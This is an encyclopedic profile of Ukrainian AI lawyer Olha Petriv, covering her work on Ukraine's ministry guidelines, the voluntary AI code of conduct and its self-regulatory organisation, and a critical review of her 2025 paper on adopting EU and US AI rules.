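# Olha Petriv, Ukrainian AI lawyer: career, policy work and public views

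## Olha Petriv's career and her work for Ukraine's digital ministry

Olha Petriv is a Ukrainian lawyer who specialises in artificial intelligence. She works at the Center for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a non-governmental organisation in Kyiv, and sits on the expert committee that advises Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation on AI. Ukraine has no AI law yet, but it is seeking membership of the European Union, which would oblige it to adopt the EU's AI rules. For now the ministry relies on guidance and voluntary commitments, and it writes much of that guidance with outside lawyers, academics and company staff. Petriv has contributed to several of the texts that Ukrainian companies and newsrooms currently have in place of a law.

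CEDEM's staff profile, *Olha Petriv*, gives the fullest account of her roles. She is an AI lawyer in CEDEM's Independent Media department, a member of the ministry's AI committee, and a member of the ethical and legal working group for Ukraine's national large language model. She has also represented CEDEM at the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) of the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation, while the CAI was drafting an international treaty on AI. Outside CEDEM, she founded a startup called Mahaon.

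The profile has no dates, and no reliable public source gives her legal education or the year she joined CEDEM. The ministry listed her as a contributor to guidelines in November 2024 and June 2025. CEDEM's 2025 annual report, *Річний звіт*, records that she attended a United Nations forum in Norway that year as the organisation's AI lawyer. The Council of Europe's *Ukrainian AI Legal Expert Warns of Growing Disinformation Threat* confirms her CEDEM post and her committee seat.

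Mahaon's AI system answers a child's question by writing an explanation suited to the child's age and turning it into a narrated video of up to 40 seconds. CEDEM calls Petriv the company's founder, while Tkach (2025), in *From «why?» to wisdom*, an article for the Ukrainian technology outlet Vector, lists three co-founders, with Petriv as chief executive. She is responsible for strategy and for keeping the technology within ethical guidelines. The team had the idea in autumn 2023 and put a first web version online in February 2025. By May 2025 the company reported more than 700 active users, 8% of them paying, and a $25,000 grant. Petriv was therefore an AI developer herself when she helped to write the ministry's advice to AI developers.

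### CEDEM and the AI committee

Three media lawyers, Taras Shevchenko, Ihor Rozkladay and Tetyana Oleksiyuk, founded CEDEM in February 2005 as the Institute of Media Law. According to CEDEM's *Who we are*, it took its present name in 2016, after its work had spread beyond the media. It now works mainly on independent media, civil society and the rule of law. Its staff draft and lobby for legislation, oppose bills they consider restrictive, and advise and train journalists, activists and officials.

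CEDEM's media department handles AI, alongside copyright, social media and support for the public broadcaster. CEDEM's project page *Artificial Intelligence* lists deepfakes, information manipulation and personal data among the problems its experts analyse. Journalists faced these problems early, which helps explain why AI sits with media. CEDEM was already publishing on AI in 2024, when it released *Інструменти штучного інтелекту* (2024), a guide to AI tools for civil-society groups. With the ministry and the AI committee, it also initiated a voluntary code of conduct for companies, for which Petriv is the contact person.

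The AI committee, formally the Expert and Advisory Committee on the Development of Artificial Intelligence, operates under the ministry. Its members give advice and help draft documents, which the ministry publishes under its own name. In the 2024 and 2025 guidelines, the ministry also accepts sole responsibility for the content.

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *AI Committee* page lists Petriv as an ordinary member, with her CEDEM job title and no subgroup post. The page lists 35 people in total, most of them from outside government, including computer scientists, a schoolteacher, commercial lawyers and staff of companies such as Grammarly and Ajax. The committee's secretary and at least one ordinary member are ministry officials. Oleksii Molchanovskyi of the Ukrainian Catholic University chairs the committee. Tymofiy Mylovanov, president of the Kyiv School of Economics,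 is co-chair and heads the subgroup on AI regulation. Other subgroups deal with public administration, education, and defence and security. Anyone can apply to join the committee.

Some of the same people work on the language model that the ministry is developing with Kyivstar, a mobile operator, as a Ukrainian counterpart to the models behind ChatGPT. dev.ua's *Who will shape the brain of Ukrainian AI* reported that in 2025 the ministry and Kyivstar appointed leaders for four areas: technical, ethical and legal, cultural and historical, and linguistic. Molchanovskyi took the technical area, and Olena Andriienko, another committee member and a lawyer at the advertising group Publicis, took the ethical and legal one. She was to set a framework for responsible use of data, make the training texts transparent and check that the model's outputs comply with the rules. Wider expert teams were to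 follow. CEDEM places Petriv in the ethical and legal team but does not describe what she has done there.

### Ukraine's plan for regulating AI

The government's first general statement on AI was the Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which it approved in December 2020. According to *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, a survey by the law firm CMS, the government chose priority areas for AI development, adopted the OECD's AI principles and acknowledged that Ukrainian law needed updating. In October 2023 the ministry followed with a more specific roadmap for regulation, under which businesses would first get tools to prepare for the provisions of the EU's AI Act and Ukraine would then implement them.

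The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets duties according to the harm a system could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to let people know that they are dealing with a machine or looking at synthetic content. Most other systems face few new obligations, and general-purpose models have separate rules. The Verkhovna Rada Research Service, which works for Ukraine's parliament, notes that the Act also applies outside the EU. A Ukrainian company that sells an AI product in the EU therefore has to comply, whatever rules Ukraine adopts.

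In June 2024 the ministry published its White Paper, *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні* (Rumiantsev, 2024), which explains how Ukraine is to move from voluntary rules to a law of this kind. The paper has little legal weight. It describes itself as a consultation version and an analytical paper, and states that it is not a public policy document under Ukraine's law on law-making. Hordii Rumiantsev, the lawyer responsible for the text, is also listed as a member of the AI committee.

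The ministry calls its plan a bottom-up approach. *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Kozhukhar and Petrenko, 2026) describes its two stages. The first, which the ministry expected to last about two to three years, imposes no new legal obligations. Companies can test products in a state-supervised regulatory sandbox before putting them on the market, and they can sign the voluntary code. The ministry issues recommendations for particular sectors, such as the media, education and the legal profession. The White Paper also provides for a method of assessing an AI system's effect on human rights, voluntary labels on which developers disclose a system's design and training data, and a legal advice platform aimed at developers outside the sandbox. In the second stage, parliament would pass a law similar to the AI Act, with risk-based obligations, a transitional period for some provisions,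 and an authority able to impose sanctions.

The argument for this order is that strict rules introduced too early would burden Ukrainian companies before either they or the state were ready to apply them. Kozhukhar and Petrenko add that the AI Act has become a less certain model because the EU has been working to simplify it. The drawback is that, in the meantime, a company that ignores the ministry's guidance breaks no AI rule, so anyone harmed by an AI system has to rely on older laws, such as those on personal data, copyright and consumer protection. The scheme excludes military AI. The ministry reasons that restrictions there would put Ukraine at a disadvantage against Russia, and it leaves the matter to international humanitarian law.

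On this timetable, the first stage should be ending about now. CMS puts the planned submission of a bill in the fourth quarter of 2026, and SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026) reported in June that work on one had begun.

### The documents she worked on

CEDEM credits Petriv with contributing to four ministry documents. One is an "AI Development Roadmap", presumably the regulatory roadmap of October 2023. The roadmap is a plan that gives companies little practical instruction beyond starting to prepare for rules like the EU's. The evidence that she contributed to the roadmap and the media recommendations is CEDEM's profile, while the other two documents name her.

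The media recommendations came out on 24 January 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. They are non-binding, and the OECD lists the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator as responsible for them. The digital ministry's English version, *Guidelines on the responsible use of artificial intelligence in the news media*, recommends that editors tell audiences when and how they use AI, label AI-generated content, and leave final control with a human. Under the guidelines, an article's author and newsroom remain responsible for it even if AI helped to prepare it.

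Some of the advice goes beyond transparency. News organisations should not publish AI-generated news that imitates real footage or real people. They also should not use generative AI to add or remove anything in authentic photographs, video or audio, except where human rights or the law require it (blurring a face, for example). Editors should still ask whether labelled AI material would mislead people, especially on a painful subject.

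The war's influence is clearest in the annex, a checklist for choosing AI tools. An editor looks up where the developer is registered and does business, who ultimately owns it, where its servers are, and which country's law and courts govern the contract. If any answer is Russia, Iran or North Korea, the risk is "unacceptable", and one unacceptable risk rules the tool out.

The next document, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Рекомендації щодо відповідального використання ШІ* (November 2024), covers intellectual property. It advises developers, rights holders and users separately, and starts from an unusual feature of Ukrainian law. Since 1 January 2023, a special right, distinct from ordinary copyright, has protected material that a computer program generates without direct human participation. The material must differ from similar things that already exist, and generating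 it must not infringe anyone else's rights. Protection lasts 25 years from the start of the year after the material was generated. If a person made even minimal creative choices, the result counts as an ordinary work of authorship.

Much of the practical advice follows from what that law leaves open. It has no default rule on who owns AI output. Possible owners include the program's authors, the holders of rights in the program and its lawful users. A service's terms of use can settle ownership, so users need to read them, and the guidelines explain how. The guidelines also warn developers that copying protected works into a training dataset generally requires permission or a legal exception, and that Ukraine's exception for text and data mining is narrow, covering scientific publications and research purposes. Rights holders can opt out of this exception, and the guidelines describe how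 to do so, how to protect works by technical means, and how to use prompts to gather evidence that a system has used their work.

The ministry names Petriv among the 15 people who worked on these guidelines. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Рекомендації з відповідальної розробки систем із використанням технологій штучного інтелекту* (2025), the June 2025 recommendations for developers, also lists her among 15 people. Ten names appear on both lists, so a fairly small group has been writing this guidance. Neither list shows who worked on which chapter, so there is no basis for attributing any particular passage to Petriv, including the one on human rights, which is closest to CEDEM's usual concerns.

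The developers' document is the broadest of the four. It covers training data, fine-tuning, the choice of a language model, human rights, consumer protection, copyright, privacy and competition law, but leaves out national security and defence. One of its more concrete recommendations is that the human overseer of a high-risk system should be able to override its output or stop it safely with a button, and should guard against trusting it too much.

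### One piece of advice in detail

The chapter on human rights contains a five-step impact assessment that draws on HUDERIA, the CAI's non-binding method for judging how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The chapter's example for the assessment is a company that wants to spend less on human moderators and have AI remove insults, hate speech and other unwanted posts.

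The company first identifies the rights at stake and what could go wrong. Here the risk comes from the training data. If past moderators were too quick to delete posts by certain linguistic or cultural groups, a system trained on their decisions may do the same, while still missing some real hate speech. That threatens freedom of expression and equal treatment.

Next it consults the people affected. The developers in the example lack expertise in human rights, so they bring in outside specialists, hold focus groups with users and talk to human rights organisations. They record complaints and suggestions to use in later changes to the algorithm.

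In the third step, the company grades each risk as low, medium or high. It considers how many people an error would hurt, how often errors are likely, and how easily it could undo the damage, for example by restoring a deleted post. In the fourth step, it draws up a plan with deadlines, a budget and named people in charge. Prevention takes priority over compensation, so the company first reworks the training data and the algorithm, and should consider dropping a feature it cannot make safe. It then adds human moderators where needed and gives people whose posts were deleted a way to appeal.

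The last step is monitoring. The company should do a new assessment if complaints or wrong decisions increase, or if the law, the model or the supplier's terms change. It can return to the step the change affects instead of starting over.

A team without a lawyer could follow this guidance, which makes it useful for small companies. It is weaker as a standard because it sets no threshold for "high" risk and leaves the form of the assessment to each developer. Two companies could both follow the advice and still grade the same moderation system differently. An editing error also repeats the text from the fourth step word for word in the example under the monitoring step, so the reader never sees what monitoring the system would involve, such as how many wrongly deleted posts should prompt the company to re-examine its training data.

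## The voluntary AI code that Ukrainian companies signed

Companies that sign the voluntary code agree to report every year on what they have done. This goes a little further than the guidelines Petriv worked on, which are non-binding advice. Work on the code began in 2024 with a declaration of intent, and a memorandum later set up an organisation to apply it.

### From a declaration to an organisation

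Nine companies signed the Ukrainian Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Declaration on Self-Regulation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* on 24 September 2024. They accepted that AI systems can harm people, but also said that regulation should take proper account of Ukrainian businesses' interests. They listed eight principles and agreed to send people to a group that was to finish drafting a code within three months. In an announcement carried in UNN's *9 Ukrainian IT companies sign a declaration*, the ministry promised that the new standards would help companies make safer products, compete and attract investment.

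The declaration's signature page lists the signatories but not their companies. Most of them also signed the later code, which identifies eight of the nine companies: Grammarly, MacPaw, DroneUA, Winstars.AI, Gametree.me, YouScan, EVE.calls and Valtech. The ninth was probably LetsData, a startup that detects disinformation campaigns. The page seems to repeat another executive's name where the name of LetsData's chief executive should be.

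The drafting group met its deadline. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2024) is dated 16 December 2024 and has 14 signatories. dev.ua's *Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe, Preply and 10 other IT companies* describes the five newcomers: SoftServe, one of Ukraine's largest software companies; Uklon, a ride-hailing service; Preply, which matches students with tutors; LUN, which runs property search sites; and Bluebird, which makes military electronics.

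The signatories had also promised to support the creation of a self-regulatory organisation within six months. Fourteen companies signed its founding memorandum on 30 June 2025, two weeks late. Bluebird, one of the 14 signatories of the code, was missing, and Yieldy, a software company that builds AI into business processes, had joined. Press coverage at the time did not explain the change. The code excludes national security and defence, so it would have covered little of Bluebird's main business, which may be why the company dropped out.

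As far as the evidence goes, Petriv's role was organisational. CEDEM says she coordinated the self-regulation process that led to the code and is the contact for companies that want to join. The code lists no authors, so it is unclear whether she wrote any of it. CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association, a trade body for technology companies, form the new organisation's secretariat. The memorandum does not name the secretariat's staff.

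Commenting on the launch in the IT Ukraine Association's *ITU Joins the Secretariat of Ukraine's First Self-Regulatory Organisation* (2025), Petriv called the process a bold step and said it proved that Ukrainian companies are "capable of setting the tone for the responsible development of technologies worldwide". That was generous, because the companies had agreed on a procedure but none had yet filed a report under it.

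### What the code requires

The code's eight principles are a risk-based approach, safety and robustness, privacy and data protection, equity and fairness, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, awareness building and leadership, and intellectual property. Each is a general commitment followed by a list of actions that "may" count as compliance. A company chooses from these or finds its own, and applies the code only as far as its internal policies, trade-secret agreements and other contracts permit. How much it should do depends on the system's risk, which it judges with an OECD classification framework.

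Under the fairness principle, companies must design their systems to avoid discrimination and must train them on representative data. The recommended actions include putting one person or unit in charge of a system and having them regularly assess its effect on human rights, checking that the training data reflect the population by gender, age, social status and place of residence, and looking for biases in the data before using them. The list also includes refraining from social scoring, from manipulating people's behaviour and from real-time facial recognition, unless the law expressly allows it. The AI Act bans social scoring, whereas avoiding it is only one of several suggested ways to comply with the code.

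Of the code's principles, human oversight offers the most to people outside the company. A human must be able to review and correct an AI system's decisions, and users must be able to challenge decisions that have legal or other significant consequences for them. To support this, the company can set up a channel for users' complaints to reach the person overseeing the system, monitor the system's outputs for accuracy and bias, and give employees a way to report unethical uses to a manager. But the code is non-binding, as the OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2025) notes, so a user whose complaint goes unanswered cannot rely on it in court.

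The code also requires very little in its initial phase. After six months of preparation, a company counts as compliant if it has put at least one example of the principles into practice and described it in its report. There is no date for raising this requirement.

### How companies report, and what can follow

The memorandum, which the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine (2025) hosts on its website, creates two kinds of participant. Signatories promise to follow the code. Members also run the organisation, with one vote each, and the 14 founders became members automatically. To sign, a company must provide at least one piece of evidence that it works with AI. This can be technical documentation of its own system, a team of AI specialists, real use of its own AI, or public activity in the field, such as participation in conferences or hackathons. To become a member, a company also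 needs a recommendation from an existing member.

Every signatory must report to the secretariat at least once a year, by 31 January for the previous year, so the first reports were due on 31 January 2026. The code provides only for circulating these reports among the signatories, and the memorandum does not require public reporting, although the IT Ukraine Association wrote in July 2025 that companies must report "publicly". The code also commits each company to publishing some material every year about how it is applying the principles, for which a blog post is enough.

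According to dev.ua's *14 leading Ukrainian IT companies signed a memorandum*, the companies developed the report template together with the ministry, CEDEM and the IT Ukraine Association. A company filling in the template first describes how it uses AI and which departments the report covers. For each of the eight principles, it states whether the principle applies and, if so, lists the relevant internal documents and when it last reviewed each one. The report ends with the company's plans for the coming year, and the company can name an independent third party that has confirmed the information.

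This makes the report mostly a list of policies. The template has no field for test results, complaints or things that went wrong, although the memorandum requires companies to report any violations they find and the code requires them to describe the problems they encounter. A company could attach this information, but one that only fills in the form will leave it out.

The secretariat analyses the reports and can issue conclusions or recommendations. The template that CEDEM helped develop lets the organisation request further information, check a company's reasons for treating a principle as inapplicable, and ask what an outside verifier did. The memorandum also mentions audits but does not specify who would carry them out or pay for them.

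A commission drawn from the members examines suspected breaches, and the company can give its explanation and evidence. The secretariat can issue a formal warning with a deadline, or demand corrective action and an extra report. The company may also temporarily lose some of its membership rights, but there are no fines. If it misses the deadline, ignores the demand or breaks the code at least twice, the secretariat asks the general meeting to expel it.

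Before the vote, the company has 20 days to explain itself, and time to fix the breach if possible. More than half the members must take part, and a simple majority of those taking part decides. With 14 members, five votes could be enough to expel a company. The company then has 15 days to appeal to the same members, and the appeal needs the support of at least 51% of all members, which is eight votes.

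The rules make expulsion quite easy, but members might hesitate to use it. If the company is a member, everyone who votes to expel it has to sign the minutes, and the members are businesses in the same national industry that may be each other's clients or partners.

### A ride-hailing company files its report

In *Ethical implementation of AI*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site Mezha, EVE.calls founder Oleksii Skrypka described the kind of case the code might address. A taxi service's algorithm may raise fares in certain districts, or for passengers whose profile suggests they can afford to pay more. Skrypka considers this hidden discrimination and says such practices can do real damage without formally breaking any law.

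A hypothetical ride-hailing company (not Uklon) has a pricing model that sets fares by time of day, demand and pick-up point. In January, an employee fills in the template. The risk, safety and privacy sections are straightforward because the company has a policy on each and can enter the dates. In the fairness section, a company may mark the principle as inapplicable if, for instance, it does not use AI to make decisions about individuals or groups. The employee might argue that this applies because the model prices trips and uses no information about the passenger.

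The secretariat can challenge this. If residents of one outlying district always pay more for the same distance, the model treats a group of people differently, even if nobody intended it. Suppose the company accepts the point, marks the principle as applicable and lists its pricing policy, last reviewed in October. The form is then complete, and the secretariat knows that a policy exists and when it was last reviewed, but it still has no information about fares.

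To get any further, the secretariat has to request more information, such as a comparison of fares in different districts at times of similar demand. If the comparison showed that passengers in one district paid 12% more for no good reason, the secretariat would issue a warning and set a deadline, perhaps two months, for the company to correct the model and file an additional report. If the company refused, the members could expel it, and its name would be removed from the public list of signatories. It could still use the same model, and passengers who had overpaid would get no money back through the organisation.

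According to a note at the end of the template, companies should include only the principles that they implemented, or did some work on, during the year. Read literally, this lets the company leave out fairness without having to argue that it does not apply. Because one example is enough in the initial phase, the company could comply with the code by adding a notice to its app that an algorithm sets the fare.

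### The case for the code and the objections to it

Supporters of the code mainly argue that it prepares companies for a future law and earns them trust. Oleksandr Bornyakov, then a deputy minister at the digital ministry, said in the IT Ukraine Association's announcement that companies adopting high standards early would gain the confidence of investors, partners and clients, and that the state would later spread their best practices across the market. CEDEM likewise presents self-regulation as the first stage of the bottom-up approach.

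Volodymyr Kubytskyi, head of AI at the software company MacPaw, told Komersant Ukrainian (*Ethics and responsibility*, 2025) that businesses should already be writing internal policies compatible with future legislation. He also expected the new association to become a partner of the state in shaping AI policy. This reason for joining is less public-spirited but sensible, because companies that help run a voluntary scheme are well placed to influence the law that follows it. MacPaw told Mezha that it wanted to help define the rules and not just adapt to them.

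Other members wanted different things from the code. Oleksandr Chumak, chief technical officer of Uklon, offered to share his company's internal policies on AI tools. Uklon has 16 applications of language models and other machine-learning models in its services. Chumak sees the code as one part of a system that also needs state regulation. Andrii Kusyi, head of LetsData, hoped that common rules, audits and regular reports would raise trust in Ukrainian AI products abroad.

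The argument that the code prepares companies for the AI Act is more convincing than the argument that it builds trust. A company that has put someone in charge of its AI systems, written a risk policy and reviewed it every year has started on the documentation and risk management that the Act requires for high-risk systems, though much work would remain. Trust is harder to establish this way because an investor who cannot read a company's report learns only that the company signed the code. The supporters gave no example of an investor or client who had considered even that.

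Oleksandr Krakovetsky, who heads the software company DevRain and has written a book on generative AI, raised several objections in the same Mezha article. He first argued that the companies had not really created an organisation, but had signed a memorandum that has no legal force and serves to draw attention to the subject. He is largely right. The memorandum sets up a general meeting and a secretariat, but it does not provide for registering a legal entity, and the heaviest penalty for a company is expulsion. It is more than a declaration, though, because companies must report by a deadline, which a company that did nothing after signing would miss.

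He also argued that ethics, unlike law, lacks clear and universal criteria. The code does not specify whether it is unethical for a company to use services from OpenAI, Anthropic or Midjourney while copyright holders are suing them, or to automate the design of advertising banners if designers then lose their jobs. Where the code is more definite, as on personal data, Krakovetsky pointed out that it often repeats what the law already requires.

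The reports do little to meet this objection, because they show whether a company has a policy but not how good the policy has to be. The secretariat could gradually develop criteria through its conclusions on individual reports, as courts develop case law. This would help other companies only if the secretariat published its conclusions or at least shared them with all the signatories, and the memorandum requires neither.

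Krakovetsky also worried about cost. He said a real project that followed every principle would become far too long and expensive, and he doubted that Ukrainian companies could manage it when OpenAI and Meta, with all their resources, are not transparent enough about how they train and test their models. But no company has to follow every recommendation, and a small one could probably fill in the reporting template in a day or two once it has its policies. The light reporting requirements keep costs low but also make the scheme vague. If the secretariat required fare comparisons and bias tests from every company, it would have much better evidence of ethical conduct, but Krakovetsky's concern about cost would become a serious one.

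He said the initiative deserved support, but he wanted specific standards and a clear way to check them. Under his proposal, companies could assess low-risk products themselves, while products that affect people's lives and safety would need independent verification and certification. Companies would also test their systems for bias or manipulation using independent industry benchmarks. The template's optional line for a third party is a small step in this direction. Making it compulsory for the riskiest systems would address more of his criticism than any other single change, and would spare most companies the expense.

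### The first reports

None of the reports due in January 2026 appears to be public. The pages on AI in CEDEM's own annual report, published in June 2026, describe the companies' duty to report but do not mention any report that a company had filed. The companies may still have met the deadline, because they had no obligation to publish, but nobody outside the organisation can tell how many of them reported, what they wrote or whether the secretariat asked any of them for more.

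Membership does not seem to have changed either. Under the memorandum, the organisation must update its published list within 30 days of admitting a new member, and the list still consists of the 14 founders. The ministry gave the same number in June 2026, when it announced that Ukraine was moving on from self-regulation to drafting a law, according to Sud.ua's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026). In September, the ministry met the IT Ukraine Association to discuss how companies could adapt to the AI Act. The association's account of the meeting, *Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), does not mention the self-regulatory organisation, although the association is half of that organisation's secretariat.

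## Her 2025 paper on which foreign AI rules Ukraine should adopt

In August 2025, weeks after the 14 companies signed their memorandum, Petriv and Spesyvtseva argued in *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use* that Ukraine needed binding rules as well. They saw the memorandum and the ministry's guidance as part of building a responsible culture around AI, but wrote that the state's main task was now to develop regulation, particularly on who is responsible for decisions that AI systems make or carry out.

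Petriv's co-author, Olena Spesyvtseva, is a copyright and media lawyer in Petriv's department at CEDEM. The paper does not credit chapters to either of them individually, so its views belong to both. The Kyiv office of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, published it as part of a foreign-policy analysis project run by the Centre for International Security. That is probably why the paper covers national security at such length, a subject the ministry's guidance for developers leaves out.

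### Why the authors look to both the EU and the US

They use the EU as their legal model, pointing to Ukraine's plan to join and its obligations under the EU Association Agreement. They also regard the EU as the world leader in digital regulation, citing the data protection law it adopted in 2016.

The AI Act does not yet bind Ukraine, so they recommend "voluntary and initiative approximation to EU law". This would be voluntary for the state, but a Ukrainian law that copied the Act's duties would be compulsory for companies. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, so unless the accession treaty allowed a transition period, Ukraine would need a working regulator, and its companies would need their documentation, on the day it joined. Starting now would let Ukraine choose the order of the work and correct its mistakes before then.

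Copying the EU's AI Act into Ukrainian law has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Once Ukraine joined the EU, the Act would apply directly, so parliament would have to repeal most of the copy and keep only the parts that the EU leaves to member states, such as naming the supervising authority. Until then, Ukraine would have to keep amending its law to match the Act, which the EU is still changing.

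Petriv and her co-authors want Ukraine to adopt regulatory tools from the US. They describe the US as having no general AI law, with presidential orders, narrow federal bills, state laws and agency programmes each covering part of the subject. They conclude that Ukraine should find "a golden mean" by combining voluntary standards, targeted legislation and coordination between agencies.

Their evidence for the American half is mixed. They associate US flexibility with innovation but give no figures on investment or new companies. They also complain that US companies face a "compliance puzzle" of 50 different regimes and contradictory signals from Washington. This makes a reasonable case for borrowing particular American tools, but a weak one for the American system as a whole.

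### The ten recommendations

Four of the ten recommendations are broader than the rest. The authors want a national AI strategy, a regulatory framework accompanied by public education, more investment through public-private partnerships, and participation in international standard-setting, but they give little detail on how to achieve any of these.

Petriv and her co-authors want Ukraine to adopt the AI Act's risk classes and its rules on transparency, safety and responsibility. Under the Act, the main responsibility for a high-risk system falls on its provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market or into service under their own name, even if someone else designed it. A Kyiv company that put its own logo on a foreign tool for screening job applicants would therefore become the provider, giving a regulator one company to hold to account. The Act sets duties and fines but leaves compensation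 largely to other laws, so it does not settle who would compensate a rejected applicant. Petriv and her co-authors call responsibility for AI decisions the most urgent gap, and Ukraine would need to go beyond the Act to fill it.

Petriv and Spesyvtseva's most practical recommendation is to adopt the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as a voluntary national standard. The framework is a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. They propose translating it and recommending it to public bodies, starting with those responsible for national security. The state could then make compliance a condition of its contracts, so suppliers to the Security Service or the border guard would have to follow the standard even though no law required it.

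That would work faster than legislation, but the NIST framework calls for measuring a system's errors without setting an acceptable level, so officials would still have to write the requirements for each purchase. Petriv and her co-authors also suggest using the HUDERIA impact assessment. They expect the NIST framework to reduce bureaucracy, but a supplier that also had to complete HUDERIA and the AI Act's risk management would do much of the same work three times.

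Their strictest proposal is a legal rule that "human makes the final decision". It would prohibit full autonomy in critical scenarios and require security bodies to test systems in simulations and log their decisions. They mention automated threat detection, identity checks at the border and the analysis of cyber risks. They do not define "critical", and the right level of human control differs between these uses. An officer can take a minute to look at a traveller's face, but no one could approve every blocked connection fast enough during a cyberattack. A workable law would probably require a human to approve each decision about a person, and let software act within preset limits against malicious traffic.

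The proposal for a coordination council is less convincing. The paper calls for an independent ethics body to check that AI respects human rights, and proposes a council under the Cabinet of Ministers. Its members would include the digital and interior ministries, the Security Service, military intelligence, the National Academy of Sciences and the national cybersecurity centre. It would be useful for these bodies to agree on common methods. But several of them would be the main users of the systems the council is supposed to check, and the list includes neither the parliamentary human rights commissioner nor any civil-society group. Ukraine would do better to give coordination and oversight to separate bodies.

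The paper also proposes a national computing resource called U-AIRR, modelled on an American pilot that gives scientists access to computing power and data. Ukrainian research teams would receive grants of time on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. The resource would be built on state cloud infrastructure with private partners. The paper mentions teams working on security, defence, threat detection and disinformation. It does not estimate the number of chips or the cost.

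Finally, they would amend the Electoral Code to require political campaigns to disclose their use of AI or deepfakes. This would bind parties and candidates, who can be identified and punished, but it would do much less about anonymous accounts or foreign propagandists, who don't intend to label anything.

### A face-matching system moves from the army to the border

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the paper, the exclusion ends when someone uses the system for another purpose, such as law enforcement, and whoever does so must make sure it complies with the Act.

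Suppose that Ukraine is already an EU member and a company builds a system for military intelligence that matches the faces of enemy soldiers against a database. The Act does not apply to this military use. The border guard then buys the system to compare travellers with a list of wanted people. The Act applies to this civilian use and classes identifying people at borders as high-risk. If the border guard only compared each traveller with their own passport photograph, the high-risk category's exception for checking travel documents would apply.

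The change of purpose may also affect accuracy, because images of soldiers mostly show men of fighting age. A system developed on those images may have a much higher error rate for women, children and older travellers than the army found in its tests. Under the Act's requirements on data quality and accuracy, the provider would have to check this before the system went into use.

Even a small error rate can produce many false matches at a busy crossing. If 10,000 people pass each day, a system that wrongly matches one in 1,000 flags 10 innocent travellers daily. If it also finds one wanted person a week, officers see 70 false matches for every correct one. Under the paper's rule, an officer would have to confirm each match before detaining anyone. The Act generally requires two people to verify each match, but it lets EU or national law waive this at borders where that would be disproportionate.

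The recommendations would make the most difference now, while the Act does not apply in Ukraine. If the purchase contract included the NIST framework, the border guard could demand error rates for different groups before paying. Logs would record how often officers overruled the system, and simulations could show whether they approved every match when the queue grew long. The proposed council could issue one method for all security bodies, so the border guard and the police would not each invent their own.

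The paper misstates the EU AI Act's rules on biometric identification. According to the paper, the Act prohibits processing personal data for this purpose, except for law enforcement. The Act's ban is much narrower and applies to law enforcement itself. Police may not use biometrics to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, with a few exceptions such as searching for a missing person. The Act treats most other remote biometric identification as high-risk and allows it under conditions. A Ukrainian legislator who relied on the paper's version could prohibit systems that the EU permits.

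### Mistakes in the account of US law

The US chapters contain several errors of date and status. The White House budget office issued memorandum M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, under President Biden. The authors write that the office issued it "to avoid leaving AI uncontrolled", two months after President Trump loosened AI policy with Executive Order 14179 in January 2025. Trump's order required the office to revise the memorandum, and M-25-21 replaced it on 3 April 2025, four months before the paper came out. The authors may have confused the two memoranda.

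They also wrongly describe M-24-10 as setting minimum requirements for the most powerful AI models, when it governed how federal agencies used AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Their claim of a "regulatory pendulum" depends partly on this mistake, because they present the order and the memorandum as opposing policies in force at the same time. The memorandum that replaced M-24-10 kept testing and human oversight for high-impact government uses, so the US had not abandoned such controls.

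The paper dates the TAKE IT DOWN Act to January 2023 and describes it as a bill before Congress. The bill it links to reached the Senate in January 2025, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The Act criminalises publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Creating such an image is not in itself an offence under the Act, although the paper says it is.

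Petriv and her co-authors make similar mistakes about two other bills. The CREATE AI Act, which would make the American research resource permanent, dates from March 2025, not March 2023. The American Privacy Rights Act had lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2025, but they describe it as stuck in committee. They also describe one Virginia bill, HB 697, first as a measure against fraud and later as a ban on sexual images. For their proposal on political advertising, they cite Texas and Virginia as states that restrict AI manipulation of public opinion, but none of the laws they describe from those states concerns elections. Texas has had an election deepfake law since 2019, which would have been a better example.

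The authors could have caught most of these errors by opening their links. The link for M-24-10 leads to a compliance plan with September 2024 in its file name, and the links for the two 2025 bills include the number of the Congress that began in January 2025. Many links in these chapters also contain a tag that ChatGPT adds to the web addresses it supplies, so the authors, or someone else working on the text, probably used ChatGPT to find sources. This is common and unobjectionable if a person then checks the sources. It is unclear from the tags whether ChatGPT caused any of the errors.

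Most of the paper's recommendations still hold despite its errors, because the NIST framework and the American computing pilot are real and Ukraine can study them directly. But the errors make the paper an unreliable guide to what US law requires.

### Would copying the AI Act hurt Ukrainian companies?

Critics of the EU model fear it will drive investment away. The Коментарі Україна blog post *Пастка на €35 млн* ("The €35 million trap") contrasts European "hyper-regulation" with the hundreds of billions the US and China are investing in advanced models. According to the post, blindly copying the AI Act could deprive Ukraine of its technological future. The sum in the title is the Act's largest fixed fine.

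Many Ukrainian technology companies cannot avoid the Act in any case, because they have clients in the EU. Vladyslav Kaprytsia (2026), a technology contracts lawyer, argues in the legal newspaper Zakon i Biznes that contracts are a bigger risk than fines for most service companies, because European clients will pass their own obligations on to suppliers. Most of these companies only use AI systems that others built, so they have the lightest duties.

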